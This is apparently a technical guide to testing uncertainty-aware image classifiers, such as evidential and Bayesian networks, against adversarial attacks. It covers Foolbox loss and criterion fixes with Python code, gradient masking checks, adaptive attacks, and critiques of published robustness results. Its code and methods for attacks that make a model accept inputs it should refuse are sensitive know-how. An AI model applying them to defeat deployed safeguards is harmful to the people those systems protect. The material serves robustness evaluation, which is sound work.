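By default, Foolbox's success flags record whether an input is misclassified, without accounting for the classifier's uncertainty. An attack can therefore have a success rate near 100% even when an uncertainty-aware system refuses most of the resulting inputs. Conversely, an overconfidence attack on correctly classified inputs can work perfectly and have a success rate of zero.

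The simplest remedy is to ignore the flags, compute the uncertainty of the clipped inputs and compare it with the acceptance threshold. For in-distribution inputs, the tester should also record which accepted predictions are wrong.

Another remedy is to replace the criterion, which is the rule Foolbox uses to judge whether an attack succeeded. Foolbox 2 included a criterion called `ConfidentMisclassification`, which required the probability of a wrong class to exceed a threshold. In Foolbox 3, the tester has to write this criterion as a short Python class. The noise and decision-based attacks can use any criterion, so they can then search for accepted inputs. PGD works only with criteria that contain labels or target classes, which it needs to compute its loss. Changing what PGD optimises therefore requires a new loss function.

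Restarts have a similar problem because Foolbox's `repeat` method selects the best run by success and distance, not by uncertainty. A tester who wants the run with the lowest uncertainty has to write their own restart loop.

### Evidence in place of logits

Foolbox's PGD maximises the cross-entropy of the model's outputs, which it treats as logits. An evidential model usually outputs evidence, which is never negative and can be large. If a ten-class model outputs 40 units of evidence for the correct class and none for the rest, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 1 − 4×10⁻¹⁷, which rounds to exactly 1 in the usual single precision. The gradient for the correct class is then zero. If the last layer is a ReLU, the gradients for the other classes are zero too, because a ReLU is flat where its output is zero.

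PGD then never leaves its random starting point and returns an image with uniform noise added. Accuracy under PGD is about the same as under random noise and does not fall with more steps, so the model looks robust to gradient attacks even though the test never used gradients. Rounding can weaken attacks on ordinary networks too, and *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) proposes a loss to reduce the problem.

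The fix is to make the model return ln α_k, where α_k = e_k + 1. The softmax of these values is α_k/S, which is the model's predicted probability, so the default loss works as intended. In the example, α is 41 for the correct class and S is 50, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the evidence for the correct class is 1/50 − 1/41 = −0.0044, which is small but usable. Summing the exponentials of the outputs recovers S.

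### Inputs without a true label

Foolbox's standard attacks require a label for every image, but an OOD image has no correct class. If a tester gives a digit classifier pictures of clothing with their FashionMNIST labels, about nine in ten will count as misclassified before the attack begins, assuming that labels and predictions are unrelated. The success rate will therefore be high even at ε = 0. According to Foolbox's *FAQ* for version 2, attacks return such inputs unchanged. The salt-and-pepper attack in version 3 also returns them unchanged, so the tester measures coverage on clean images.

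PGD does change them, but in a direction that depends on the meaningless label. With outputs of ln α_k, its loss is ln S − ln α_y, where y is the label supplied. If the model has no evidence for class y, α_y is 1 and the loss is ln S, so PGD raises the total evidence and unintentionally works as an overconfidence attack. If y is the predicted class, PGD begins by removing the evidence for it, which usually makes the model less certain. Two testers with the same model, images and budget could therefore report opposite effects by supplying different labels.

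To avoid this, the tester can supply the model's own predictions as placeholder labels and use a loss that does not depend on them. The next sketch does this for an evidential network `net` and a threshold `T` on S. It also defines a criterion for the salt-and-pepper attack.

```python
class LogAlpha(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net):
        super().__init__()
        self.net = net                     # returns evidence
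    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.log(self.net(x) + 1)

class EvidencePGD(fb.attacks.LinfPGD):
    def get_loss_fn(self, model, labels):  # labels unused
        return lambda x: model(x).exp().sum()

class Accepted(fb.criteria.Criterion):
    def __repr__(self):
        return "Accepted"
    def __call__(self, perturbed, outputs):
        return outputs.exp().sum(axis=-1) >= T

fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(LogAlpha(net).eval(), bounds=(0, 1),
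                         preprocessing=prep)
dummy = fmodel(ood_images).argmax(dim=-1)
_, clipped, _ = EvidencePGD(steps=100)(
    fmodel, ood_images, dummy, epsilons=epsilons)
for eps, x in zip(epsilons, clipped):
    S = fmodel(x).exp().sum(dim=-1)
    print(eps, (S >= T).float().mean().item())   # coverage

noise = fb.attacks.SaltAndPepperNoiseAttack()
_, _, accepted = noise(fmodel, ood_images, Accepted(),
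                       epsilons=[1.0, 2.0, 4.0])
```

Here the mean of each row of `accepted` is the coverage under salt-and-pepper noise, with ε measured in L2. Negating the loss turns `EvidencePGD` into an underconfidence attack.

PGD still cannot start if a ReLU network gives an OOD image no evidence for any class, because the gradient of S is then zero. The tester can instead compute the loss from the ReLU's inputs and use the network's real outputs to measure coverage.

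### Models that give a different answer each time

With Monte Carlo dropout, calling `eval()` on a PyTorch model switches dropout off, so every pass gives the same prediction, the variance is zero, and a system that thresholds the variance accepts every input. If dropout stays on, each success flag depends on a single random pass. An input that Foolbox marked as misclassified may be classified correctly on the next pass, and Foolbox lists non-deterministic models as a possible cause of this.

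The remedy is to switch only the dropout layers back on and average several passes inside the wrapped model. For a network that returns logits, the `forward` method could return

```python
torch.stack([self.net(x).softmax(-1)
             for _ in range(30)]).mean(0).log()
```

Foolbox also has a wrapper for averaging, called Expectation Over Transformation, which Safety CLI lists among the additions in the release after 3.3.3. It averages whatever the network returns, and averaging logits gives a different result from averaging probabilities. With two classes, logit differences of 4 and −2 average to 1, which gives a confidence of 73%, but the corresponding probabilities, 98% and 12%, average to 55%. A tester should average the same way the deployed system does.

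An attack on total entropy needs only the averaged probabilities. Variance and mutual information depend on the individual forward passes, so a loss function for either one has to run the network several times itself.

### Other toolkits

| Toolkit | What it provides | Use in an uncertainty test |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | Attacks for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX | Custom losses and criteria, as above |
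| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Attacks, defences and metrics for many frameworks | Useful for testing a defence from the same library |
| torchattacks | Attacks for PyTorch | Short code that is easy to copy and change |
| AutoAttack with RobustBench | A fixed set of four attacks, and a public ranking of models tested with it | A strong baseline for the predicted class only |
| AttackBench | A ranking of attack implementations | Choosing code that works |

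ART is larger than Foolbox and, unlike Foolbox, includes defences. Rauber and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ART followed the design of the original Foolbox and was slow for the same reason as the original. Torchattacks takes a PyTorch model without a wrapper. Its attacks generally hard-code the loss, so a tester has to edit the attack to target an uncertainty score.

AutoAttack needs little tuning, and its results can be compared with those on RobustBench. It is also far more thorough than Foolbox's default PGD. The best RobustBench result quoted in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* came from an ensemble attack of at least 4,900 iterations. But AutoAttack only tries to change the class, and part of it can also fail when the model returns raw evidence. One of its losses, the difference of logits ratio, divides the lead of the correct class over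 the runner-up by the gap between the first and third highest outputs. If only the correct class has evidence, both quantities equal that evidence, so the ratio is always 1 and its gradient is zero. Returning ln α_k does not fix this, because the other outputs are still tied at zero.

### The same attack in different libraries

Two libraries can give very different results for nominally the same attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

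They score an attack by how small its successful changes are. For each model, they plot accuracy against ε and measure the area A under the curve. A better attack lowers the curve sooner and leaves a smaller area. They also compute the area A* for an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest successful change that any implementation found for each image. The optimality of an attack is

(A₀ − A)/(A₀ − A*)

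where A₀ is the area if accuracy never fell. If A₀ is 0.9, A* is 0.3 and A is 0.45, optimality is 0.45/0.6, or 75%. The final score is the average over the models.

The largest differences involved APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack. AdvLib, in the table, is another attack library.

| Dataset and norm | Original code | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% | similar | 25.6% |
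| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 97.5% | similar | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 36.2% | 95.9% | not given |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 39.1% | 97.0% | not given |

Cinà and colleagues attribute ART's low score to its default of five random starts, where the other two use one. The extra starts used up the passes the benchmark allowed before the attack could try smaller values of ε. The gap is partly a result of that limit, and may be smaller for a tester who runs ART's version at a single ε without a limit. On ImageNet, the original code did much worse than AdvLib, which uses a different default loss, so the inventors' own code is not always a safe choice either.

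In the benchmark, Foolbox's L∞ version of BIM scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet, among the top five on both, but its L∞ version of DeepFool scored only 46.8% on CIFAR-10. The benchmark also revealed programming errors, including crashes in Foolbox's L0 version of the FMN attack and in torchattacks' DeepFool, which fails if a label equals the number of classes. Many implementations return the last input they tried instead of the best one.

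*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to audit an attack's implementation before relying on it. A high AttackBench score is evidence that the code works, but not that the attack is suitable for testing an uncertainty-aware classifier, because the benchmark scores attacks on how small a change they need to cause an error, whether or not the system would accept the wrong prediction.

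## A published comparison of gradient and noise attacks on evidential classifiers

In *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) propose a defence for evidential classifiers and test it against gradient attacks and noise. They released the work as a preprint under a different title in June 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. The abstract's claims are unchanged in the published version, and the conference slides include the preprint's main figures for MNIST.

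### How C-EDL works

The defence, conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL), needs no retraining. It takes a trained evidential network and checks whether the evidence stays stable when the image changes slightly:

1. Make T altered views of the input that a person would still label the same way. The default is five views, using rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 2 pixels and faint noise.
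2. Run each view through the network to get its Dirichlet parameters α_k and their sum S.
3. Measure how much each class's evidence varies between views. With μ_k and σ_k as the mean and standard deviation of α_k over the views, C_intra = (1/K) Σ_k σ_k/μ_k.
4. Measure how strongly classes compete within each view. For each pair of classes, r_kj = 2 min(α_k, α_j)² / (S max(α_k, α_j)), which is large when both have similar and substantial evidence. Then C_inter is the average over views of 1 − exp(−β Σ r_kj²), where the sum covers all pairs.
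5. Combine the two into a conflict score, C = C_inter + C_intra − C_inter C_intra − λ(C_inter − C_intra)².
6. Average the α_k over the views and multiply them all by exp(−δC).

The defaults are β = 1.5, λ = 0.5 and δ = 1. Suppose there are three classes and two views, with parameters (28, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10). Then C_intra is 0.70, C_inter is 0.44 and C is 0.80, so the total S falls from 30 to 13.5. If both views had given (28, 1, 1), S would have been 29.8.

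With λ = 0.5, the formula for C simplifies to

C = C_inter(1 − C_inter/2) + C_intra(1 − C_intra/2)

Neither term can exceed 0.5, so C is at most 1 and the scaling removes at most 63% of S. If the average S over the views is more than 2.72 times a total-evidence threshold, the system accepts the input however much the views disagree.

### The models and the test

Barker and colleagues compared C-EDL with seven existing Dirichlet models. They used small convolutional networks similar to LeNet and repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows the share of inputs each model accepted when MNIST was the ID data, FashionMNIST was the OOD data and the attack was L2 PGD with ε = 1.0.

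| Model | Main feature | ID coverage | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | Evidence from the density of training features | 94.72% | 61.14% |
| EDL | The standard method | 96.61% | 52.21% |
| H-EDL | Also collects evidence for groups of classes | 96.18% | 50.40% |
| R-EDL | Adds 0.1 instead of 1 to each class's evidence | 96.27% | 49.05% |
| S-EDL | Takes the median score of 50 noisy copies | 96.06% | 48.80% |
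| I-EDL | Weights the training loss by Fisher information, which is lower for classes with more evidence | 96.08% | 47.58% |
| DA-EDL | Shrinks the logits where training features are sparse | 95.16% | 28.74% |
| C-EDL | Checks five altered views | 94.18% | 15.51% |

The uncertainty score here is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet. Barker and colleagues write that EDL's coverage under this attack reaches nearly 70%, but their table gives 52.21%, and no model in it exceeds 61.14%. The ICLR slides also give 52.21%, so that is the figure to use.

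They also report accuracies of 95% to 99% for nearly every model and conclude that none of the methods harms classification. These accuracies probably count only accepted predictions. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD data, adding the conflict step to averaged views raised accuracy from 97.29% to 97.98%, while ID coverage fell from 60.53% to 54.70%. The conflict step multiplies every α_k by the same number, so it cannot change a predicted class and can raise accuracy only by rejecting more of the wrong predictions.

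### Gradient attacks and noise on standard EDL

Barker and colleagues used Foolbox to run L2 PGD, FGSM and salt-and-pepper noise attacks at three values of ε. These results are for standard EDL, again with MNIST and FashionMNIST.

| Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD | 1.16% | 1.51% | 52.21% |
| FGSM | 2.53% | 2.10% | 4.36% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 1.72% | 0.63% | 0.20% |

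The attacks behind these figures almost certainly started from FashionMNIST pictures of clothing, not MNIST digits. Coverage at ε = 0.1 is close to the 2.52% for unattacked FashionMNIST images. If the attacks had started from digits, it would be close to the 96.61% for unattacked digits. The example in the study's public code, team-daniel's *Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning*, also runs PGD on the OOD dataset, and the preprint illustrates the attack with a FashionMNIST image.

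Salt-and-pepper noise reduced coverage, the share of pictures the classifier accepted, from 2.52% without noise to 0.20% at ε = 1.0, so an attacker would have had more pictures accepted by submitting the originals.

Barker and colleagues explain the trend differently, arguing that weak noise is harder to detect than strong noise and so more likely to fool the model. If weak noise fooled the model, coverage would rise above 2.52% at ε = 0.1, but it fell to 1.72%. Coverage also fell at ε = 0.1 for six of the seven existing models. The exception was H-EDL, where it rose from 2.28% to 2.63%, well within the variation between runs. A simpler explanation is that noise makes a picture of clothing look even less like a digit, and weak noise does this less than strong noise. The results don't rule out a small rise at some ε below 0.1.

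The noise results also do not support the statement that the existing models struggle at small ε, since none of the seven accepted more than 3% of the noisy images. The reported variation between runs cannot be used to judge small differences here because it is 0.00 for many of the noise results. Ten separately trained networks are unlikely to agree so closely, so some of these values may be fractions printed as percentages.

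PGD also lowered coverage at ε = 0.1 and 0.5, but raised it sharply at 1.0. This is probably due to the problem with Foolbox's default loss described earlier. If the label supplied is the model's own prediction, PGD first removes evidence and can build up evidence for another class only with a larger budget. An attack aimed at the uncertainty score would probably get more images accepted at every ε, so 52.21% is a lower bound on EDL's vulnerability at ε = 1.0.

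### Why the three values of ε are not comparable

The attacks use different norms for ε. By the earlier conversion, FGSM's L∞ budget of 0.1 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 2.8, nearly three times PGD's largest budget.

The meaning of ε is unclear for salt-and-pepper noise. Foolbox's version of the attack measures ε as an L2 length, and a length of 1.0 is equivalent to turning one black pixel white. But Barker and colleagues describe the noise as setting a proportion of the pixels to black or white, in which case ε = 1.0 replaces every pixel. The large fall in coverage fits the second reading better, since random noise of length 1.0 would barely change the score. Neither reading allows a fair comparison with PGD at the same ε.

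FGSM had much larger budgets than PGD but achieved far less. At ε = 1.0, its single step turns every pixel with a non-zero gradient pure white or pure black, so almost nothing of the original picture remains. A step that long can easily miss inputs that would make the attack succeed.

Its 4.36% is also far from the worst case. No pixel can change by more than 1.0, so an L∞ budget of 1.0 allows any image, including every image that PGD produced to reach 52.21%. An attacker could replace the picture with an ordinary MNIST digit, which EDL accepts 96.61% of the time. A tester could run L∞ PGD at the same ε to learn whether the attack is weak because it takes only a single step.

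### What lowers coverage under C-EDL

C-EDL accepted fewer attacked images than EDL in all nine combinations of attack and ε. The difference was largest under PGD at ε = 1.0, where it also held for other uncertainty scores. The next table includes a version that averages the five views but omits the conflict step.

| Score used for the threshold | EDL | Averaged views | C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential entropy | 52.21% | 16.43% | 15.51% |
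| Total evidence | 43.41% | 14.68% | 14.28% |
| Mutual information | 49.13% | 17.68% | 17.62% |

Almost all of the improvement came from averaging the views. The conflict step lowered coverage by less than one percentage point, while results varied by about 4 to 8 points between runs. The conflict step helped more when dropout produced the views, lowering coverage from 38.81% to 21.62% with differential entropy.

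The slides also report AUROCs for separating digits from attacked images, with 0.966 for EDL and 0.983 for C-EDL. EDL accepts about half of the attacked images despite its high AUROC, so a high AUROC does not guarantee low coverage on attacked images.

The preprint does not state whether PGD computed its gradients through C-EDL's transformations, or how many steps and restarts it used. The public code passes the C-EDL model to the evaluation program before running the attack, but its example does not show which part of the model PGD attacked. If PGD attacked only the underlying network, it optimised each image for one exact position, and rotating the image could undo the attack's effect.

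The tests of individual transformations fit this explanation. With differential entropy, C-EDL accepted 18.55% of attacked images using only rotations of up to 5 degrees, and 4.07% using only rotations of up to 15 degrees. It accepted 42.20% using only the default level of noise, which does not move the image. This evidence is indirect, because stronger rotations would probably hamper an adaptive attack too. Until someone runs an attack that accounts for the transformations, 15.51% is best read as the result of one particular PGD attack.

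Using only rotations of up to 15 degrees also did much better than the default mixture, which accepted 15.51%, although ID coverage was almost the same (94.28% against 94.18%). Barker and colleagues still recommend combining the transformations as a good balance.

Using 50 views lowered coverage further, to 4.32%. Processing the dataset took 1.15 seconds with EDL, 5.12 seconds with the default five views and 48.32 seconds with 50. Even the default takes more than four times as long as EDL, though Barker and colleagues call the increase negligible.

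### The cost in ordinary inputs

C-EDL also rejects more ID inputs than EDL. The next table shows coverage for EDL and then C-EDL on all six dataset pairs. PGD had an L2 budget of 1.0 on the MNIST pairs and 0.1 on the others. Oxford Flowers contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and Deep Weeds contains photographs of Australian weeds.

| ID and OOD data | ID | OOD, unattacked | OOD, attacked |
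|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 96.61 → 94.18 | 2.52 → 2.00 | 52.21 → 15.51 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 95.42 → 92.42 | 3.23 → 1.90 | 20.88 → 3.01 |
| MNIST, EMNIST | 92.73 → 89.89 | 10.74 → 8.93 | 7.81 → 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.34 → 54.70 | 10.91 → 4.69 | 20.00 → 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.33 → 53.18 | 17.24 → 9.61 | 14.02 → 3.17 |
| Oxford Flowers, Deep Weeds | 63.67 → 47.50 | 8.87 → 1.78 | 13.57 → 1.93 |

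Barker and colleagues describe the loss of ID coverage as minimal. That is reasonable for MNIST, where the loss is 2 to 3 percentage points, but it is 10 to 13 points for CIFAR-10 and 16 for Oxford Flowers, where C-EDL rejects more than half of the ID images. Part of C-EDL's advantage may therefore come from rejecting more inputs of every kind. A fairer comparison would tighten EDL's threshold until both models accepted the same share of ID inputs.

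R-EDL did better than C-EDL on both measures for the flowers. It accepted 64.78% of ID images and only 1.25% of attacked ones.

The abstract's claim that C-EDL reduces coverage of attacked data by up to about 90% also needs adjusting. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, C-EDL reduces coverage under attack from 20.00% to 1.25%, a reduction of 94%. But it accepts 4.69% of the same kind of images without an attack, and an attacker can leave an image unchanged. Its worst-case coverage is therefore at least 4.69%, so the reduction from 20.00% is at most 77%. The same problem affects the EMNIST and CIFAR-100 results, where PGD made both models less likely to accept images.

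## Checking whether apparent robustness is real

Low coverage under attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. A test only sets an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack may do more damage. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partially. By 2020 nearly all researchers tested their defences with tailored attacks, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences and reduced the accuracy of each to substantially below the claimed figure.

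### Why gradients mislead

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. Inputs that fool the model still exist within the perturbation budget, but following the gradient does not lead to them. The usual causes are saturated outputs, randomness and non-differentiable steps.

The earlier linear classifier can illustrate saturation. It had a margin of z = 4 and a weight vector of length 4, so an L2 attack crossed the decision boundary at distance 1. Multiplying its logits by 30 raises both the margin and the weight vector's length to 120, so the boundary stays at distance 1 and every input keeps the same class.

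The derivative of the loss −ln p with respect to z is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct class. In the original classifier this is −0.018, which is enough for PGD to work because PGD discards the gradient's size. In the scaled classifier it is about −8×10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4×10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then stalls and the model looks robust, as with raw evidence in Foolbox. A random start barely helps, because a random step of length 1 in 784 dimensions typically changes z by only about 4. An attack on the entropy stalls for the same reason.

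The gradient reaches zero at a margin between 17 and 104, depending on how the program computes the loss. An evaluator can fix this by dividing the logits by a constant while computing the attack, then testing the resulting inputs on the original model.

Ordinary training can produce this problem even when no one intends a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran PGD on networks that read marks on ballot papers. For a ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles.

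If the model is random, the gradient from one pass describes only that pass. The remedy is Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), mentioned earlier as a Foolbox wrapper, which averages over n random draws r_i:

∇E[f_r(x)] = E[∇f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇f_{r_i}(x)

One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested randomly resized and padded each photograph. Its designers thought that an attack over many random choices would be computationally impossible, and the model was still 32.8% accurate under their strongest attack. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times it was tested.

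It also matters whether the attacker averages losses or probabilities. Suppose two passes give the correct class probabilities p of 0.01 and 0.9. If the attacker averages the two losses, the derivatives with respect to each pass's margin are −0.99 and −0.1, so the first pass gets about ten times the weight of the second, even though it is already wrong. If the attacker averages the probabilities and then computes the loss, the weights are proportional to p(1 − p), or 0.0099 and 0.09, so the pass that is still right gets about nine times the weight of the other.

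Non-differentiable steps include rounding pixel values, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) uses the real step in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the step were a similar smooth function. For steps that barely change the image, such as compression or noise removal, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

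Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, such as 1111110000 for 0.66. It had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ attack of 0.031, but BPDA reduced this to zero. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy from a claimed 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

Rotations and shifts are usually differentiable and need no such approximation. The attacker backpropagates from the final uncertainty score through the network and the transformation to the original pixels. If the transformation is random, the attacker averages the gradient over fresh random draws at each step. If the system combines several views of the input, the attacker must compute the loss from the combined score.

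### Checks to run, in order

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned earlier advice into automatic checks. They recommend examining the gradients on a small sample of inputs before running the full attack. The list below combines their checks with the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe. For an uncertainty-aware classifier, "success" should mean that the system accepts the attacked input.

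1. The gradient must exist and describe the loss. A zero gradient is a failure, and so is a loss that jumps around. Pintor and colleagues measure the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 and flag the input if it differs by 10% or more on average. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope that the gradient predicts in a random direction v with the measured slope, [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)]/2η. Agreement is not enough on its own, because in the saturated example both are zero.
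2. More iterations must not weaken the attack. Failure is a success rate that falls as steps are added, or one that is still rising at the last step. Two flawed evaluations had stopped after 7 and 10 steps. If success falls, the program may be returning the last input instead of the best one, as Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of Foolbox, ART, Torchattacks and CleverHans.
3. A large enough budget must succeed. Success should never fall as ε grows, and it should eventually reach 100%. With pixels from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image plain grey, so no classifier of ten equally common classes can exceed 10% accuracy. The 4.36% coverage under FGSM at ε = 1.0 in the evidential comparison fails this check, since that budget allows any image.
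4. Iterated attacks must beat one-step attacks with the same norm and budget. If FGSM gets more inputs accepted than PGD, PGD is probably stuck.
5. Gradient attacks must beat noise and query search. Failure is random sampling, say of 100,000 points per input, or a query attack that finds accepted inputs where PGD finds none. A transfer attack that does better is also a warning. Against adversarially trained thermometer encoding, transferred inputs lowered accuracy to 67% when the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.

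Another way to run the last check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence based on image compression and got comparable results, which suggests that the real gradient was of little use.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence, which Tramèr and colleagues broke, masks its gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. The original evaluation used 20 to 40 steps of PGD. Even with 400 steps, the loss still fluctuated and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then estimated an average gradient around each image from 20,000 random perturbations. Attacking with these estimates reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 13.1% to zero, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained version.

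Random search needs a baseline when the model's predictions are randomised. Against another of the thirteen defences, a few thousand random perturbations per image brought MNIST accuracy below 50%. But the model also misclassified unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the model misclassified it. A tester should submit the unchanged image as many times as the attack submits perturbed versions, and compare the results.

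Passing these checks does not prove that a model is robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a test of the attack. The tester gives the network a new two-class output, built so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the perturbation budget, and measures how often the attack finds one. The pass mark is 0.95. One published attack scored 0.04, then 1.0 after the testers froze layers that should not have been changing and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no single procedure yet handles all of deterministic models, randomized models, multimodal models, and AI agents.

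### Adaptive attacks

Even an attack that optimises its objective perfectly will fail if the objective is wrong. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defended system, including its detector and any input transformations. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker should design it after the defence is final and be limited only by the stated threat model.

One of the thirteen defences shows why the attack's objective matters. Its detector adds noise to an input and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. It catches ordinary PGD because PGD makes the model abnormally confident, and it catches attacks that seek the smallest change because they stop so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the class. The designers had already attacked the defence with PGD combined with EOT, with little success, and they claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

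Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the vector of logits. The attacked image gets not only the wrong class but also an ordinary level of confidence. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none once the attack averaged this objective over the noise. The same method should work against any score computed from the logits, including entropy and total evidence, because matching the logits of an accepted image matches its score too.

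Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. A tester who runs several attacks should combine their results for each input. If two attacks each fool the system on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either one but zero against an attacker who can use both.

### Comparing a detector with known classifiers

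Some claims about detectors are implausible even before anyone attacks the detectors. A detector here is a classifier that can refuse inputs. It is robust to changes of size ε on an input x if it classifies x correctly and either refuses or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that such a detector can be turned into a classifier that cannot refuse inputs and is robust to changes of size ε/2.

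The resulting classifier handles a possibly attacked input x̂ as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, output its label.
2. Otherwise, search every point within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that point's label.

If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. A similar argument shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, though that detector may reject more clean inputs.

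For a neural network, however, nobody can search every point in step 2 in a reasonable time, so the classifier exists but is not practical. The theorem therefore does not rule out a good detector. Tramèr argues that the implied classifier would still be surprising, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does.

A tester can use the result to check published figures. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly missed at most 19% of attacks of L2 length 4.0 and refused 20% of clean inputs, and its classifier had an error rate of 5%. Even if these failures never overlap, robust accuracy is at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56%. The theorem then implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy against attacks of length 2.0, when the best Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than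 any then known. One of the 12 was the early dropout-based detector that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017.

The theorem needs every starting input to have a correct class, so it says nothing directly about OOD inputs.

### The dispute over Bayesian networks

Whether Bayesian neural networks resist attacks without special training depends on how one reads vanishing gradients. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that averaging over the posterior cancels the gradients an attacker needs:

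1. Suppose the data lie on a thin surface in the input space, and a network fits them perfectly everywhere on it. The loss is then zero all over the surface, so it can rise only in directions that leave the surface.
2. The data do not determine what the network does in those directions. For any infinitely wide network that fits the data and slopes up in one of them, another fits equally well and slopes down by the same amount.
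3. A Bayesian network averages over both, so the slopes can cancel.

The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process. Its average output at x is a weighted sum over the training inputs, Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i), where K measures similarity. Take the simple case K = g(x·x_i), and suppose that the data lie on a flat subspace through the origin. If v is a direction perpendicular to the subspace, the slope along v is

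Σ_i c_i g′(x·x_i)(v·x_i) = 0

because v·x_i is zero for every training input. The full proof also covers the similarity functions of common wide networks.

The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, a flat data surface and the exact posterior, none of which holds in practice. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the slopes to cancel approximately in more realistic cases. They also note that the slopes cancel only when averaged across networks, so each individual network keeps its own. The proof also covers only points on the data surface. The function may still slope near a point where its slope is zero, and PGD with a random start begins off the surface.

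The experiments used MNIST and FashionMNIST, with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.05. Gradients shrank when averaged over more posterior samples, and Bayesian networks resisted FGSM, PGD and C&W better than ordinary ones. Across more than 1,000 networks, those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became more robust as they became more accurate, while ordinary networks became less robust. Bayesian networks also resisted ZOO, a query attack that estimates gradients from differences between outputs.

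Two of these results call for caution. FGSM did about as well as PGD, although PGD should be clearly stronger. ZOO was meant to rule out gradient masking, but if the outputs round to exactly 0 and 1, the output differences it relies on are zero and it may fail too. An attack that uses only the predicted class would avoid this problem.

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind two earlier versions of this work, *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) and the 2022 preprint of the journal article. They found that the code averaged the gradients of separate losses instead of computing the gradient of the average prediction's loss. It also applied softmax twice, and the networks' logits were so large that many gradients rounded to zero. They fixed the first two errors, divided the logits by 100 during the attack, and reran it on MNIST. The table gives accuracy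 under attack, in percent.

| Network | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

PGD did slightly less damage than FGSM in the reported figures, which is a warning sign under the fourth check. Part of the fall may come from a larger budget, since Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, compared with 0.1 in the journal article. But Feng and colleagues also compared Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller budgets and found no significant difference.

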